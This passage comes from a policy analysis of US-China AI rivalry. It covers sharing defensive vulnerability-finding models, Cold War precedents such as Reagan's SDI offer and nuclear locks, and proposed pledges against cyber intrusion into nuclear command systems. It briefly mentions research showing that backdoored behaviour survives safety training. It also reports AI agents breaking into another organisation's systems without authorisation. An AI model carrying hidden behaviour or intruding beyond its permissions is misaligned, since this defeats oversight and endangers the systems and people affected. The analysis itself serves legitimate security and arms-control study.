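The effect on repairs is easier to judge, because a company without the best tool will usually find fewer of its own flaws. Chinese vendors' disclosures rose only modestly after Glasswing began, and if Tulongfeng works as 360 claims, they should soon rise faster. Independent researchers could also check whether a sample of its verified flaws are real, new and fixed by the vendors. Until Chinese vendors catch up, their customers probably have more unrepaired flaws than if those vendors had been allowed to use Mythos. The American lead over China may therefore last longer in practice than the gap between the two countries' models suggests.

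## Offers to share protection with an adversary

The United States keeps its strongest AI models from China, a policy that treats a better-protected rival as a loss. Schelling's padlock example suggests that it is a gain, since a rival that cannot protect itself has more reason to strike first. The United States has faced this choice before. In the 1960s it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to share a missile defence with the Soviet Union, but the United States never shared one.

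### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to develop weapons, some of them in space, that could shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet leaders worried that the United States might attack first, destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and rely on SDI to stop the few that survived. According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan offered to share SDI even before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find the offer credible.

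Reagan tried again at Reykjavik. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), a declassified American record, shows that on the first afternoon he told Gorbachev the United States had neither the ability nor the aim to do what the Soviets feared, which was to strike first and then hide behind its defences. He proposed a treaty to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles that would also commit the United States to sharing "the benefits of strategic defense". He argued that once the missiles were gone, a shield could not help either side win a nuclear war and would only guard against cheating and third countries.

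Gorbachev answered at the end of the session that he could not take Reagan's offer to share seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that giving away its high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records this exchange.

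Reagan repeated the offer the next morning. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he promised a binding treaty and said the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly limited missile defences, and Gorbachev instead asked both sides to give up their right to leave it for ten years and to keep SDI research inside laboratories. Otherwise, he said, one side could act behind the other's back while both were cutting their missiles.

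The last American proposal, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, accepted the ten years but kept the right to do any testing the treaty allowed. The leaders disagreed about how much testing it allowed, and the summit ended without a deal. The National Security Archive also records that the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the proposals would require "an exceptional level of trust".

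Reagan seems to have meant his offer, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt it. The United States restricted sales of even ordinary machinery to the Soviet Union, yet Reagan was promising its most advanced weapons technology. The order of events also favoured the Americans, who would share a defence only if it worked, perhaps years later and under another president, while the Soviet Union gave up missiles in the meantime. A treaty would have helped less than Reagan suggested, because the United States could withdraw from it, as it did from the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

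Gorbachev also could not be sure that SDI was only a defence. His interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, later recalled that some on the Soviet side feared lasers in space could hit targets on the ground, though the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov thought this extremely difficult. American supporters of SDI had similar fears about Moscow, and the Heritage Foundation's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* warned that the Soviets might break out of the ABM Treaty and build a nationwide defence first. Each side feared a period in which only the other had a shield, and a promise to share it later offered no protection during that period.

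### Who got the nuclear locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. It protects the owner's enemies as well as the owner, and it is almost useless for attack. A lock on a Soviet missile, for example, could protect Americans from a rogue Soviet officer. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. The Soviet Union later used locks of its own design, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosures influenced that decision.

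The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, compares this case with American dealings with China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. He argues that the complexity of a technology affects whether one state can safely share it with another. The early locks were fairly simple, so a general description was useful even if the two sides did not work together. More complex locks are part of the weapon's design. To share them, engineers have to explain things that no manual contains, which may reveal how their own warheads work. Sharing then depends on trust between the experts, which takes years to build.

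China showed interest in the locks in the 1990s, when American and Chinese weapons scientists were visiting each other's laboratories, but the United States withheld them. Later in the decade, accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs helped end the visits.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007. American officials decided that the law did not allow them to share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Pakistani officials were also wary of American parts in their warheads, because a hidden "kill switch" might let Washington disable them.

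Russia received much more after the Cold War. The United States paid for safer containers and better-guarded storage sites, and weapons laboratories in the two countries worked together for years. Russia was then weak and fairly friendly, and its scientists already knew how to build advanced warheads, so American engineers could reveal less to them.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It accepts that the United States may again have its own reasons to make a competitor safer, and says that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. But it warns that technical help could also advance Chinese AI, and suggests that risk management protocols or incident reporting would be safer subjects for talks. Such talks might make a crisis easier to manage, but they would not fix any software.

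Even contact between experts has become harder. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. NTI helped to hold an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026. If Ding is right, such contacts will matter more for complicated forms of AI assistance than for simple ones.

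A government that trusts its locks may also spread its weapons among more units and keep them readier to fire, since it worries less about losing control of them. Software repairs carry a milder version of this risk, because a state with better-protected networks may feel freer to attack other states' networks.

### When both sides are protected

Reagan assumed that a defence everyone had would threaten no one. Charles Glaser (1984) had already challenged this in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*. He took the best case for missile defence, in which each superpower could prevent the other from destroying it, and asked whether that world would be safer than one in which each could destroy the other in retaliation.

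His main objection was that it would be fragile. A hundred more warheads make little difference when each side already has thousands that can reach their targets, but if neither could get any through, a side that found a way to deliver even a few would gain great power over the other. Both would therefore keep searching for a way past the other's shield and fear that the other had found one. Nobody could test a shield against a full attack, so neither side could be sure how well its own would work.

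Glaser also thought that removing the threat of nuclear destruction could make a conventional war between the superpowers more likely. Such a war might still become nuclear if one side rebuilt its offensive forces or found a gap in the defences. His argument shows that giving both sides the same defences does not by itself make peace more secure, though it does not show that every defence is harmful.

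Imperfect shields raise a more immediate problem. In *Star Wars*, a debate printed in 1986, the defence analyst John Pike argued that if both sides had "leaky" defences, the one that struck first could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. Suppose each side has 1,500 warheads and a shield that can stop 300. If one side launches all its warheads, 1,200 get through. If that attack leaves the other side with only 300 warheads, the attacker's shield can stop them all. Because the two sides started out equal, either could gain this advantage by striking first.

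The writer Lionel Abel objected in the same debate that equal defences should leave the two sides equal. They are equal before an attack, but crisis stability depends on how much each would gain by striking first. Pike's conclusion also depends on how many warheads survive the first strike. If most of the victim's warheads are on submarines that nobody can find, the victim can still overwhelm the attacker's shield, and the attacker gains little.

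The missile shield planned under SDI threatened the Soviet Union because it might have stopped Soviet retaliation. Repairing the software in a rival's warning systems and communications instead makes its retaliation more reliable, and does not protect it from missiles. The giver loses the chance to disable those systems by cyber attack, but if it does not plan to strike first, it gives up little and gains a rival that is less afraid of being struck.

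Glaser's worry about fragility applies more strongly to software. A single undiscovered flaw can undo years of repairs, and a new model may find it next month. A state that believes its networks are secure can therefore lose confidence quickly. To prevent this, the two sides would have to keep sharing fixes as their models improved.

### Drexler's case for defensive stability

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful about mutual defence. His essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* starts from the premise that no state can know it will win such a race, because experts disagree about what current models can do and AI increasingly speeds up its own development. States also do not know which systems their rivals have already broken into. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went undetected inside critical American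 infrastructure for years until 2023.

More certainty could be worse, because a side that believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was losing for good might see this as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. Drexler's alternative is "defensive stability", in which AI helps both sides build and deploy defences that make each less vulnerable. It would depend on "structured transparency", inspections that let each side confirm what the other's systems can and cannot do without exposing sensitive details.

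Drexler's companion essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, gives illustrative values to the choices. Mutual defence is worth 95 to each side. If one side seeks dominance while the other cooperates, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both seek dominance, each could end up anywhere between those extremes. Drexler thinks informed states would choose mutual defence if they were confident in each other, and that states fail to choose it mainly because they assume it is technically impossible.

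His numbers show that the problem goes deeper than this. A state that knew its rival would cooperate could still gain 5 points by cheating. Cooperation lasts only if each side has a good enough chance of catching the other before the cheating pays off. Suppose that catching a cheat sends both sides back to the race, which has an average value of 0, and that the chance of catching it in time is d. Cheating is then worth

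100 × (1 − d)

and it falls below 95 once d is above 5 per cent. If mutual defence were worth only 50, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. Drexler acknowledges that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary", so the higher figure may be closer to how some governments think.

Drexler takes his account of what makes defence stabilising from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states fear each other least when defence has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects advanced AI to help meet both conditions. A dual-use model that finds software flaws does not meet the second condition today, but a finished fix for a flaw comes much closer.

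Timing is a bigger difficulty. Drexler expects AI to produce provably secure software first and very large numbers of verifiably defensive weapons last, once the industry to build them exists. He therefore allows for a "late pivot", in which states compete for now and turn to defence later. An AI advantage lasting a few months would probably come before that turn. Drexler's argument gives rivals a reason to develop inspection methods early, but it is less useful to a government that fears an attack this year.

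He proposes that a state which understands the benefits of mutual defence push a reluctant rival towards it, preferably by warning where the race is heading rather than by threatening punishment. China might take such warnings as threats if they came from a country that was also restricting its access to chips and models.

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for narrower common ground in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They judged each area by whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. The most suitable areas were shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems, which are close to what Drexler's structured transparency would need. Neither proposal would give China a flaw-finding model.

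### Four things a state could share

Most arguments about sharing defensive AI treat it as a single decision, although the United States could give China quite different kinds of help.

| What the leader shares | What the rival gains for defence | What it gains for attack | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished fixes | Repairs for known flaws, once installed | Knowledge of flaws in machines that still lack the fix | That the fix hides no new weakness |
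| Reports of flaws | Time to repair its products before attackers find the flaws | Usable flaws until the fix spreads | That the leader is not keeping the worst flaws for itself |
| Scanning as a service | Flaws found in software that only the rival uses | Little, if the provider checks who owns the code | That the provider does not tell its own spies what it finds |
| The model itself | The ability to search all its own systems | The ability to search the leader's systems too | That the provider will not watch or cut off its use, or that a downloaded copy has no hidden behaviour |

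The United States already shares many finished fixes with China, because anyone can install repairs to open-source software. But publishing a fix also shows attackers the flaw, so each country stays exposed until its own operators install it. If American companies need six weeks and Chinese power plants need six months, the Chinese plants stay open to attack for about four and a half months longer. Publishing a fix could therefore leave a rival worse off for a while. Helping slow operators install fixes would protect them more than sending the fixes sooner, but it would require the kind of prolonged contact that Ding found depends on trust.

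A fix is easier to trust when the recipient can read it. Chinese engineers can inspect a change to Linux line by line, though even open code can hide a back door. In 2024 a developer discovered that a trusted volunteer had planted one in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. With closed products the recipient has to rely much more on the vendor, which raises the same worry about a kill switch that Pakistan had.

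Privately warning a Chinese vendor about a security flaw is risky because China's 2021 rules require the vendor to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not a fix exists. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) how such reports can pass from the ministry's system to other bodies, including some with ties to Chinese intelligence. An American who gives such a warning should therefore assume that the Chinese state will know about the flaw within two days.

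How much this matters depends on who uses the product. If only Chinese factories use a certain controller, a report about it gives Chinese hackers no American targets. If American offices also use the vendor's routers, the report could help those hackers break in before a fix is ready. For shared open-source software, the finder can usually avoid the problem by writing to maintainers outside China, so that Chinese users get the fix when everyone else does.

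The rules also forbid people to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Even a permitted report can lead to penalties at home. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used software component. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

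Microsoft's experience shows how sharing reports of flaws can go wrong. Since 2008 it has given selected security firms, some of them Chinese, details of flaws shortly before releasing the fixes, so their products can block attacks at once. It expelled one Chinese firm in 2012 for leaking. In July 2025 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China attacked its SharePoint software around the time the firms received their advance notice. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft looked into a possible leak and then stopped giving sample exploit code to firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those firms now receive a written description when the fix comes out. There is no public proof that a leak caused the attacks, but Microsoft decided that the 48-hour reporting rule was reason enough for caution.

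Chinese officials also have reason for suspicion, because the US government keeps some of the flaws it discovers for its intelligence agencies after an internal review. If Washington sent Beijing a hundred reports, Beijing could not tell whether Washington had held back the ten flaws most useful for attack. Publishing hashes of the reports would not reveal what Washington had withheld.

**Scanning as a service.** An American company, or a neutral body using the company's model, would examine Chinese software and return the flaws with suggested repairs. This would help most with software that only China uses. China would not get the model itself. The provider could also refuse to produce working exploits, and could require proof that the customer owns the code, so that a Chinese agency could not submit an American company's software to learn its weaknesses.

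But the provider would learn the weaknesses of every system it scanned, so China would help create the "one-way transparency" that Zhou Hongyi complained of. Anthropic could promise not to share the results, but it reportedly has engineers working inside the NSA. China would lose less by submitting products already on sale, since Americans can buy and scan those without asking. It would lose most by submitting military or power-grid software, which most needs protection.

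Drexler's structured transparency might offer a way round this. The two countries could run the scan on a sealed computer in a third country. Chinese inspectors would check that only they could take the code and results off the machine, and American inspectors would check that nobody copied the model. Both sides would have to trust the hardware to withstand two of the most capable intelligence services in the world. The arrangement might be worth trying first on something of modest value, such as a water company's software, where a failure would reveal little.

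If the United States gave a Chinese user full access to Mythos, the user could search Chinese systems for vulnerabilities without showing anyone the results. The user could also search American systems and use the model's answers to train a competing model. If the United States handed over the parameters, Chinese engineers could remove the safeguards, and the United States could never take the model back.

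Equal access would end the American lead, but it would not mean that both sides were protected. Maintainers have yet to fix thousands of flaws in software that both countries use. If both had the model, each could turn those flaws into weapons and might fear that the other would use them first, much as in Pike's case of two leaky shields. Sharing the model becomes safer as maintainers fix the flaws, but by the time they have fixed enough, the rival will probably have a comparable model of its own.

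A restricted version that finds and repairs flaws but refuses to build exploits would be less dangerous. Chinese companies already have capable flaw-finders such as GLM-5.2, so the restricted version would give attackers less extra help than Mythos would. Users could still pass its findings to people who know how to exploit them.

Access through an account also leaves the customer dependent on the provider. A Chinese hospital that relied on an American model would have to expect a shutdown like that of June 2026 in a crisis, when it needed the protection most. A downloaded copy would avoid that risk but might contain hidden behaviour. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour they had deliberately trained into a model could survive standard safety training.

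## Pledges to keep cyber attacks away from nuclear command systems

A restraint pledge avoids one difficulty of shared defences because the leading state doesn't have to hand over a model, code or list of flaws. It only promises to stay out of certain systems, above all the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Experts have proposed since at least 2014 that the United States and China stop breaking into each other's NC3 systems. Neither government has publicly promised to do so, though they have made a different pledge that sounds similar.

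### A human decision and an untouched network

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out letting a computer fire a country's own missiles without a person's order, but it does not bar either country from hacking the networks that carry the other's launch orders.

A pledge against intrusion would protect the information and the links that people depend on when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Even a president with sole control over that decision could decide wrongly if an intruder made the warning screens show missiles that did not exist.

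Two further promises, both from 2026, fall between these.

| Promise | Status in late November 2026 | Would it forbid hacking NC3 on a human's orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024 | No |
| Humans take part in any major military operation that uses AI | Trump and Xi agreed on it in Shenzhen, by the American account | No |
| AI may not attack NC3 on its own | Proposal by American and Chinese scholars | No |
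| Neither side breaks into the other's NC3 | Proposal only | Yes |

### How an intrusion could lead to a launch

The fullest public account of the danger is *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the result of a four-year joint project by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The researchers used only public sources but consulted current and former officials from both countries.

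Cyber attacks on nuclear command systems begin with spying. A state has good reasons to look inside its rival's NC3, since it may learn that an attack is coming or, just as usefully, that none is. But a saboteur also has to explore the system from the inside first, and so needs much the same access as a spy. As one veteran cyber operator put it, "When you are in, you are in." The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* adds that an attacker would almost certainly have to get in ahead of time. A state that wants the option of sabotage in a war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

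If the target then finds the intruder, its officials have to work out whether it is a fault, an accident or an attack, who is behind it, and whether worse will follow. Even long investigations rarely settle all of this, and in a crisis there may be no time for one. The culprit may also have left false clues, as Russian hackers did when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics with software made to look North Korean. The officials will rely on what they already thought of their rival, and in a crisis they will assume the worst.

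An attack aimed at conventional forces can cause the same alarm, because warning and communication systems often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. China may use a single command system for both kinds of missile, and some of its long-range radars may also serve both. In 2021 the Pentagon was developing a network to connect the sensors and forces of all its services, and officials described it as "intertwined" with NC3. If American hackers disabled the network that directs China's conventional missiles during a war over Taiwan, and that network also carried orders to the nuclear missiles, Chinese leaders would see their means of retaliation failing without knowing whether Washington intended it. The hackers might not know that the network served nuclear forces, because China keeps the layout of its nuclear network secret.

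A leader who doubts that orders will get through may be tempted to authorise local commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact (pre-delegation), or to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. Both make retaliation more certain, but they also make a mistaken launch easier. A false alarm can start a nuclear war if the leader launches on warning, and the failure that cuts off commanders with pre-delegated authority may also prevent the leader from revoking it. NTI has warned that commanders could also lose trust in their information and in their control over their forces.

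China and the United States are likely to misread each other here. The Chinese experts considered China the weaker side in cyberspace and assumed Washington knew that China could not disarm it. They might therefore underestimate how threatening Chinese spying inside American nuclear command systems would look. The American experts did not share that assumption.

In the wargames reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which had 580 players, those who learned that their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although some handed authority to commanders or machines. This differs from most of the literature, which, according to the study, holds that weak NC3 raises the incentive to strike first. Overconfidence was the greater danger in the games, because players who held an exploit against the other side's NC3 attacked its nuclear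 forces more aggressively. Real leaders may be more cautious, since their decisions could kill people. But if these findings hold, a pledge would be most useful for restraining the side with the AI lead.

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) also conclude that cyber operations against NC3 would make war more likely in a nuclear crisis, in large part because of secrecy. A state that has hacked its rival's NC3 cannot reveal this, because the rival would fix the vulnerability. The hacker becomes bolder while the rival still believes its weapons will work, so each expects the other to back down.

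### What the proposals would forbid

Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, proposed that the United States, Russia and China pledge not to launch cyber attacks on each other's nuclear command systems (summarised in CNAS 2014). He made the proposal in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a 2014 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that he chaired. He also proposed renouncing attacks on civilian infrastructure. A fragile norm of this kind seemed to exist already, since the three countries had apparently never used cyber attacks to do physical damage to one another. Danzig thought Washington should discuss that norm even if other kinds of cyber conflict continued or grew worse.

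His proposal on nuclear command concerned attacks. Levite and colleagues also considered banning intrusion for any purpose, including spying, and set out several ways to define what the ban would cover.

In the most ambitious version, the two countries would agree on a general description of core NC3, which could include command posts, warning satellites and radars, the weapons, the links between them and their power supplies. Alternatively, each side could give the other a list of particular systems to avoid. The list need not be complete, and either side could provide one without receiving one in return. In a third version, without lists, both sides would take extreme care around core systems. A country that found an intruder in one would tell the country it suspected, which would have to withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation. If the suspect was innocent, it could help to identify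 the real intruder. Any of these versions could be limited to peacetime.

A narrower pledge would cover satellites that both sides need for warning and communication. It could ban every kind of attack on them, or it could ban only spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and still permit jamming (blocking its signals). Jamming is alarming, but spoofing could make a system show missiles that do not exist.

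The Chinese participants generally welcomed a ban on intrusion, while most of the Americans thought it unwise or impractical. The Americans were keen on a separate proposal that each country control hackers who work from its territory or under its direction, but the Chinese doubted it was feasible. Each side seems to have preferred the proposal that would restrict the other more.

The newest proposals respond to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals published in September 2026 by two participants in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be authorised to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's NC3 or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan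 University wanted red lines to stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the term for different degrees of automation.

These proposals address attacks that no human ordered, a danger Danzig had little reason to consider in 2014. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face this way in July. If something similar happened to a military network, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether a government was responsible. But a rule against autonomous attacks would still leave a government free to order an attack itself. To cover both cases, a pledge would have to forbid intrusion by anyone and make each state answerable for its AI agents as well as its officers.

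### Checking that nobody has broken in

Arms control usually depends on counting things that satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit, such as missile silos, but neither method can show that a network is free of foreign hackers. Only the country that runs the network is in a position to search it, and it may miss a skilled intruder for years, as the United States did with the Chinese operation Volt Typhoon. If it invited its rival to help search, it would have to show the rival the systems that the pledge is supposed to protect.

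An example shows how little a clean search may prove. Suppose American officials think there is an even chance that China is inside their NC3, and that their searches would catch an intruder 30 per cent of the time. They search and find nothing. The chance that China is there is now

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

which is hardly more comforting than before. If their searches caught 90 per cent of intruders, the same clean result would bring the chance down to about 9 per cent. Each country can therefore make the other's promise more believable by getting better at searching its own networks, and it needs no inspectors for that. AI may help, though it also helps intruders to hide.

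A partial precedent is the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. Many Americans later accused China of breaking the agreement, and they could do so publicly because the victims were companies and private security firms studied the break-ins. A government whose NC3 was breached would guard that secret closely. It might not even complain to the culprit, since a complaint would reveal what it can detect and which systems it considers vital.

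The version of the pledge without lists suits these conditions best because it only requires states to respond when an intrusion is discovered. Its obvious weakness is that a guilty state can apologise, withdraw from the system where it was caught and stay in others. The pledge would still give a frightened government an alternative to raising its nuclear alert level, and a way to ask whether a third party was responsible.

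### What a state would give up

The American experts were mainly worried about deterrence. They assumed that China would start a war, probably against a neighbour that the United States had promised to defend, and they did not want to give up a means of limiting China's missile attacks. They also doubted that China would comply with a ban. The Chinese experts wanted the ban because they believed that the United States could carry out cyber attacks on China's nuclear command systems far more effectively than China could respond in kind.

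An AI lead makes the disagreement worse. The leader has more access to give up, and because its advantage will not last, it has a reason to break in now and negotiate later. The access it gains can also outlast the lead, because an intruder who is already inside may no longer need the flaw that let them in. The side that is behind is therefore likely to ask for a pledge just when the leader is least willing to grant one.

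The same short lead also gives the leader a reason to agree, because its own NC3 may soon face attacks that use a comparable model. A government that expects to lose its advantage can get more in return for giving it up early than late. Much depends on whether officials believe the lead is temporary, and people who are ahead tend to expect to stay ahead.

Secret access is also worth less than it seems, because an attacker cannot rehearse against a live nuclear system without risking discovery, and a routine update can remove the access overnight. The case for the pledge requires only that leaders might think AI could make such an attack reliable enough to disarm a nuclear state, whether or not it could. The intelligence gained through secret access is harder to replace. Satellites and human agents would still be allowed, but they may not provide the same early warning, and a state that loses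 sight of its rival's preparations could become more nervous.

Washington would more easily accept a promise that lapses when fighting starts, but such a promise would not protect nuclear command systems during a war, when protection matters most. It could still do some good, because an attacker that had kept the promise in peacetime would enter the war without any access it needed to gain in advance.

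### Where NC3 ends

A pledge to leave NC3 alone is hard to keep if it is unclear what NC3 includes. Levite and colleagues count the power supplies of nuclear command posts, which may come from the same grid as a nearby city's. A definition this broad would put much of a country's infrastructure off limits, and a state could protect its conventional forces by connecting them to nuclear ones. A narrow definition would leave out systems whose failure would still frighten a leader.

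Sharing a list of vital systems gives a rival a list of targets, and the rival may treat any system left off it as a permitted target. If a country joins the pledge but keeps its list secret, it has to accept that the other side may enter its NC3 by mistake without breaking the agreement.

The satellite pledge largely avoids the problem, because both sides would leave certain satellites alone whether those satellites served nuclear or conventional forces. On the ground, a country could help on its own by keeping its nuclear networks separate from its conventional ones. Separation would cost money and reduce efficiency, and in 2021 the Pentagon was moving toward integrating the two.

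### Restraint that needs no agreement

Because a full ban faces these obstacles, the joint study also suggests steps that a government could take alone. The most practical is to require that any attack on nuclear weapons or NC3, including a cyber attack, be approved by the same authority that would order nuclear use. In most countries this is already the case for missile strikes, but it is unclear whether it is for hacking. A 2018 presidential directive reportedly made it easier to approve American cyber operations that fall short of the use of force.

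Before anyone sought that approval, specialists would assess what the operation might set off, including whether the code could spread beyond its target and whether the victim could turn it against others. They would also weigh the intelligence the country would lose if the victim discovered the operation. This assessment matters because those who run cyber operations and those who run nuclear forces work in separate, secretive organisations and seldom talk, so a hacker may not know that a particular server relays missile warnings.

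A country can require presidential approval for intrusions into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems without the rival's trust or a definition that both sides accept. Telling the rival about the rule can also help. Americans worry that Chinese hackers operate with little supervision from the top, and Beijing could ease that worry by describing its procedures. But disclosure can backfire, because if only a president can approve an intrusion, the victim of one will conclude that the president wanted it. The rule should also cover spying inside NC3, because the danger starts there.

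Each government could also declare, publicly or through a private message between leaders, that it would regard interference with its NC3 as a grave threat and understands that the other would too. Such declarations have limited value. American experts, for example, regard China's long-standing promise not to use nuclear weapons first as unverifiable. Still, a declared rule can change behaviour inside the government that makes it. Lawyers can cite it, planners can no longer count on the forbidden option, and an officer who ignores it risks his career. Levite and colleagues suggest going further by making senior leaders answer for interference with NC3 even if they had not expressly authorised it, so that a government could no longer blame an overeager unit.

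Hardening is the measure that relies least on trust. States can keep attackers out by isolating nuclear systems, checking suppliers and connecting as little as possible to the internet. They can recover quickly from a breach if they have spare command posts, backup channels and extra power supplies. These measures work equally well against a rival, a terrorist and a stray AI agent. They also support a pledge, because a state gives up less when it promises not to attack a system it probably could not break.

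But hardening is slow. NC3 combines old and new parts that engineers have joined over decades, and even the few people allowed to see all of it struggle to understand it. A model like Mythos could help to find the flaws, but the owners of NC3 would have to trust it with their most sensitive code. Repairs would then face delays like those at a power company, so a transient window could easily close before the work is done. The Chinese experts added that they would welcome backups and isolation, but would see measures that also weakened the other side's nuclear force as a threat.

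### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Wider declarations on military AI have not filled the gap. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration from the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

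The United States and China have made more progress with each other. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, alongside several trade deals. The specific commitments came in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI).

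ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. Beijing called the talks the "AI Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "in November", while Washington promised it "by November". Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear command systems.

The channel could still matter for them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sisson said both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent getting into the other country's systems without permission. He pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in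 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A channel like this could carry the complaints that a pledge without lists depends on, but it could also go silent in a crisis. The United States and China set up a working group on cyber security in 2013 and abandoned it after the United States indicted five Chinese officers. A dialogue between their military staffs lasted only from 2017 to 2018.

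It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Press accounts of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue, though officials may have met privately or counted the leaders' talk as the exchange.

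After Trump and Xi met, Bessent described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

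Bessent's wording would do little to protect nuclear command systems, even if China accepts it. A quiet break-in to a warning system is probably not a "major military operation", and a human who approves an AI agent's general task is arguably "involved" in everything the agent does next. The understanding covers machines that act without people, while the 2014 and 2021 proposals covered actions that people might order.

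In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. But a pledge on NC3 would not limit warheads or require equal arsenals, so Beijing could support it without giving up that position. Moscow may be interested too, since the Arms Control Association describes Russia as acutely worried about cyber interference with its nuclear forces.

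## Resilience and restraint, or the threat of sabotage

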